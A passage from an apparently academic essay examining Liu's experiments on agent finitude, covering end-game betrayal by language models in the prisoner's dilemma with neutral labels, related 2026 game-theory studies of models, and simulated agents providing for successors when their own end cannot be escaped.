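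The old equilibrium without trust remains possible, and Kovařík and colleagues show that in some other games, being able to simulate hurts both players. But the example conflicts with Liu's broader conclusion. Alice can't get her money back if she hires a thief, so the deal is irreversible, yet she can trust the assistant because she can run it beforehand.

Arendt gives another reason to separate different kinds of undoing. She treats forgiveness as the remedy for deeds that nobody can undo, and argues that without it people would remain trapped by the consequences of a single act. Forgiveness has to come from someone else, whereas Liu's agents could release themselves. A rollback that required the other player's consent would be closer to forgiveness and would presumably do much less damage to trust, but Liu did not test one.

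### A game without its labels

Liu's experiments on loss, promises and provision all used small reinforcement learners. Another experiment tested a large language model in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In a repeated game, cooperating can encourage the other player to cooperate later. This incentive disappears in the last round, so betrayal becomes more tempting. The experiment therefore tests how an agent responds to the approaching end of a game rather than to a loss.

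On Liu's measure of extra betrayal near the end of the game, the language model scored 0.89 and a reinforcement learner 0.16. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels, the language model's score fell to zero in all three runs. Liu infers that the model had recognised a famous game and played it in the usual way, without working out what the last round implied.

That explanation is plausible, but a score of zero could also mean that the model no longer understood the game. Steady cooperation and steady betrayal could each produce the same score. The same small trial recorded no contributions in a related game, which Liu attributes to a probable error in reading the model's answers.

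Other models change their behaviour at the end even when the options have uninformative labels. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, labelling the options with random pairs of letters and stating the number of rounds. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models could also have recognised the game from its payoffs, so the results don't rule out a learned script. They do show that Liu's collapse to zero doesn't hold for every model.

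*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) further supports Liu's interpretation. A model with 32 billion weights cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed, but did not adjust its play as a known last round approached. The paper concludes that the model had retrieved a general association between long games and cooperation. It leaves open whether larger models can reason backwards from the last round.

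### Learning from the deaths of others

In Liu's most direct test of motivation, an agent watched others die and saw the records they left and how survivors benefited. It then had to decide whether to make a sacrifice to provide for a successor. In one condition, copying would save the observer from the same fate, while in the other nothing would.

Both kinds of observer learned what the deaths involved about equally well, scoring about 0.9. But those facing an inescapable end provided for a successor at a rate of about 0.95, compared with 0.05 for those that copying would save. The difference remained when Liu removed the cues about death, so the observers were probably not just imitating what they had seen.

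Incentives could explain this without any special motivational force. If copying will preserve an agent's skill, the agent gains little by making a sacrifice to pass it on, and a learner that follows rewards will learn not to. Someone with full fire insurance may likewise understand fires well and save nothing for repairs. Liu's result shows that an agent's own exposure to a loss can change what it does with the same knowledge, but not that death matters to the agent as it does to the child at the funeral.

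The result is also a problem for Liu's first distinction. The observers that could not escape their end still ran in a program that Liu could stop, restart or restore. By the test of resettability, their end was heteronomous, like every other simulated death. They provided for their successors anyway, which shows that this behaviour does not require an end that nobody can cancel.

Liu defines constitutive finitude in two ways. The first requires that no party "inside the system" can exempt itself, which could be true of the simulated observers. The second requires that no outsider can exempt them, which was false. Engineers can build constitutive finitude into an agent under the first definition, as Liu's closing claim that it is "constructible" suggests. Under the second, no simulation that its experimenter can restart contains it, so Liu's experiments never tested its effects. An unused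 saved copy of the observers would not have changed their choices.
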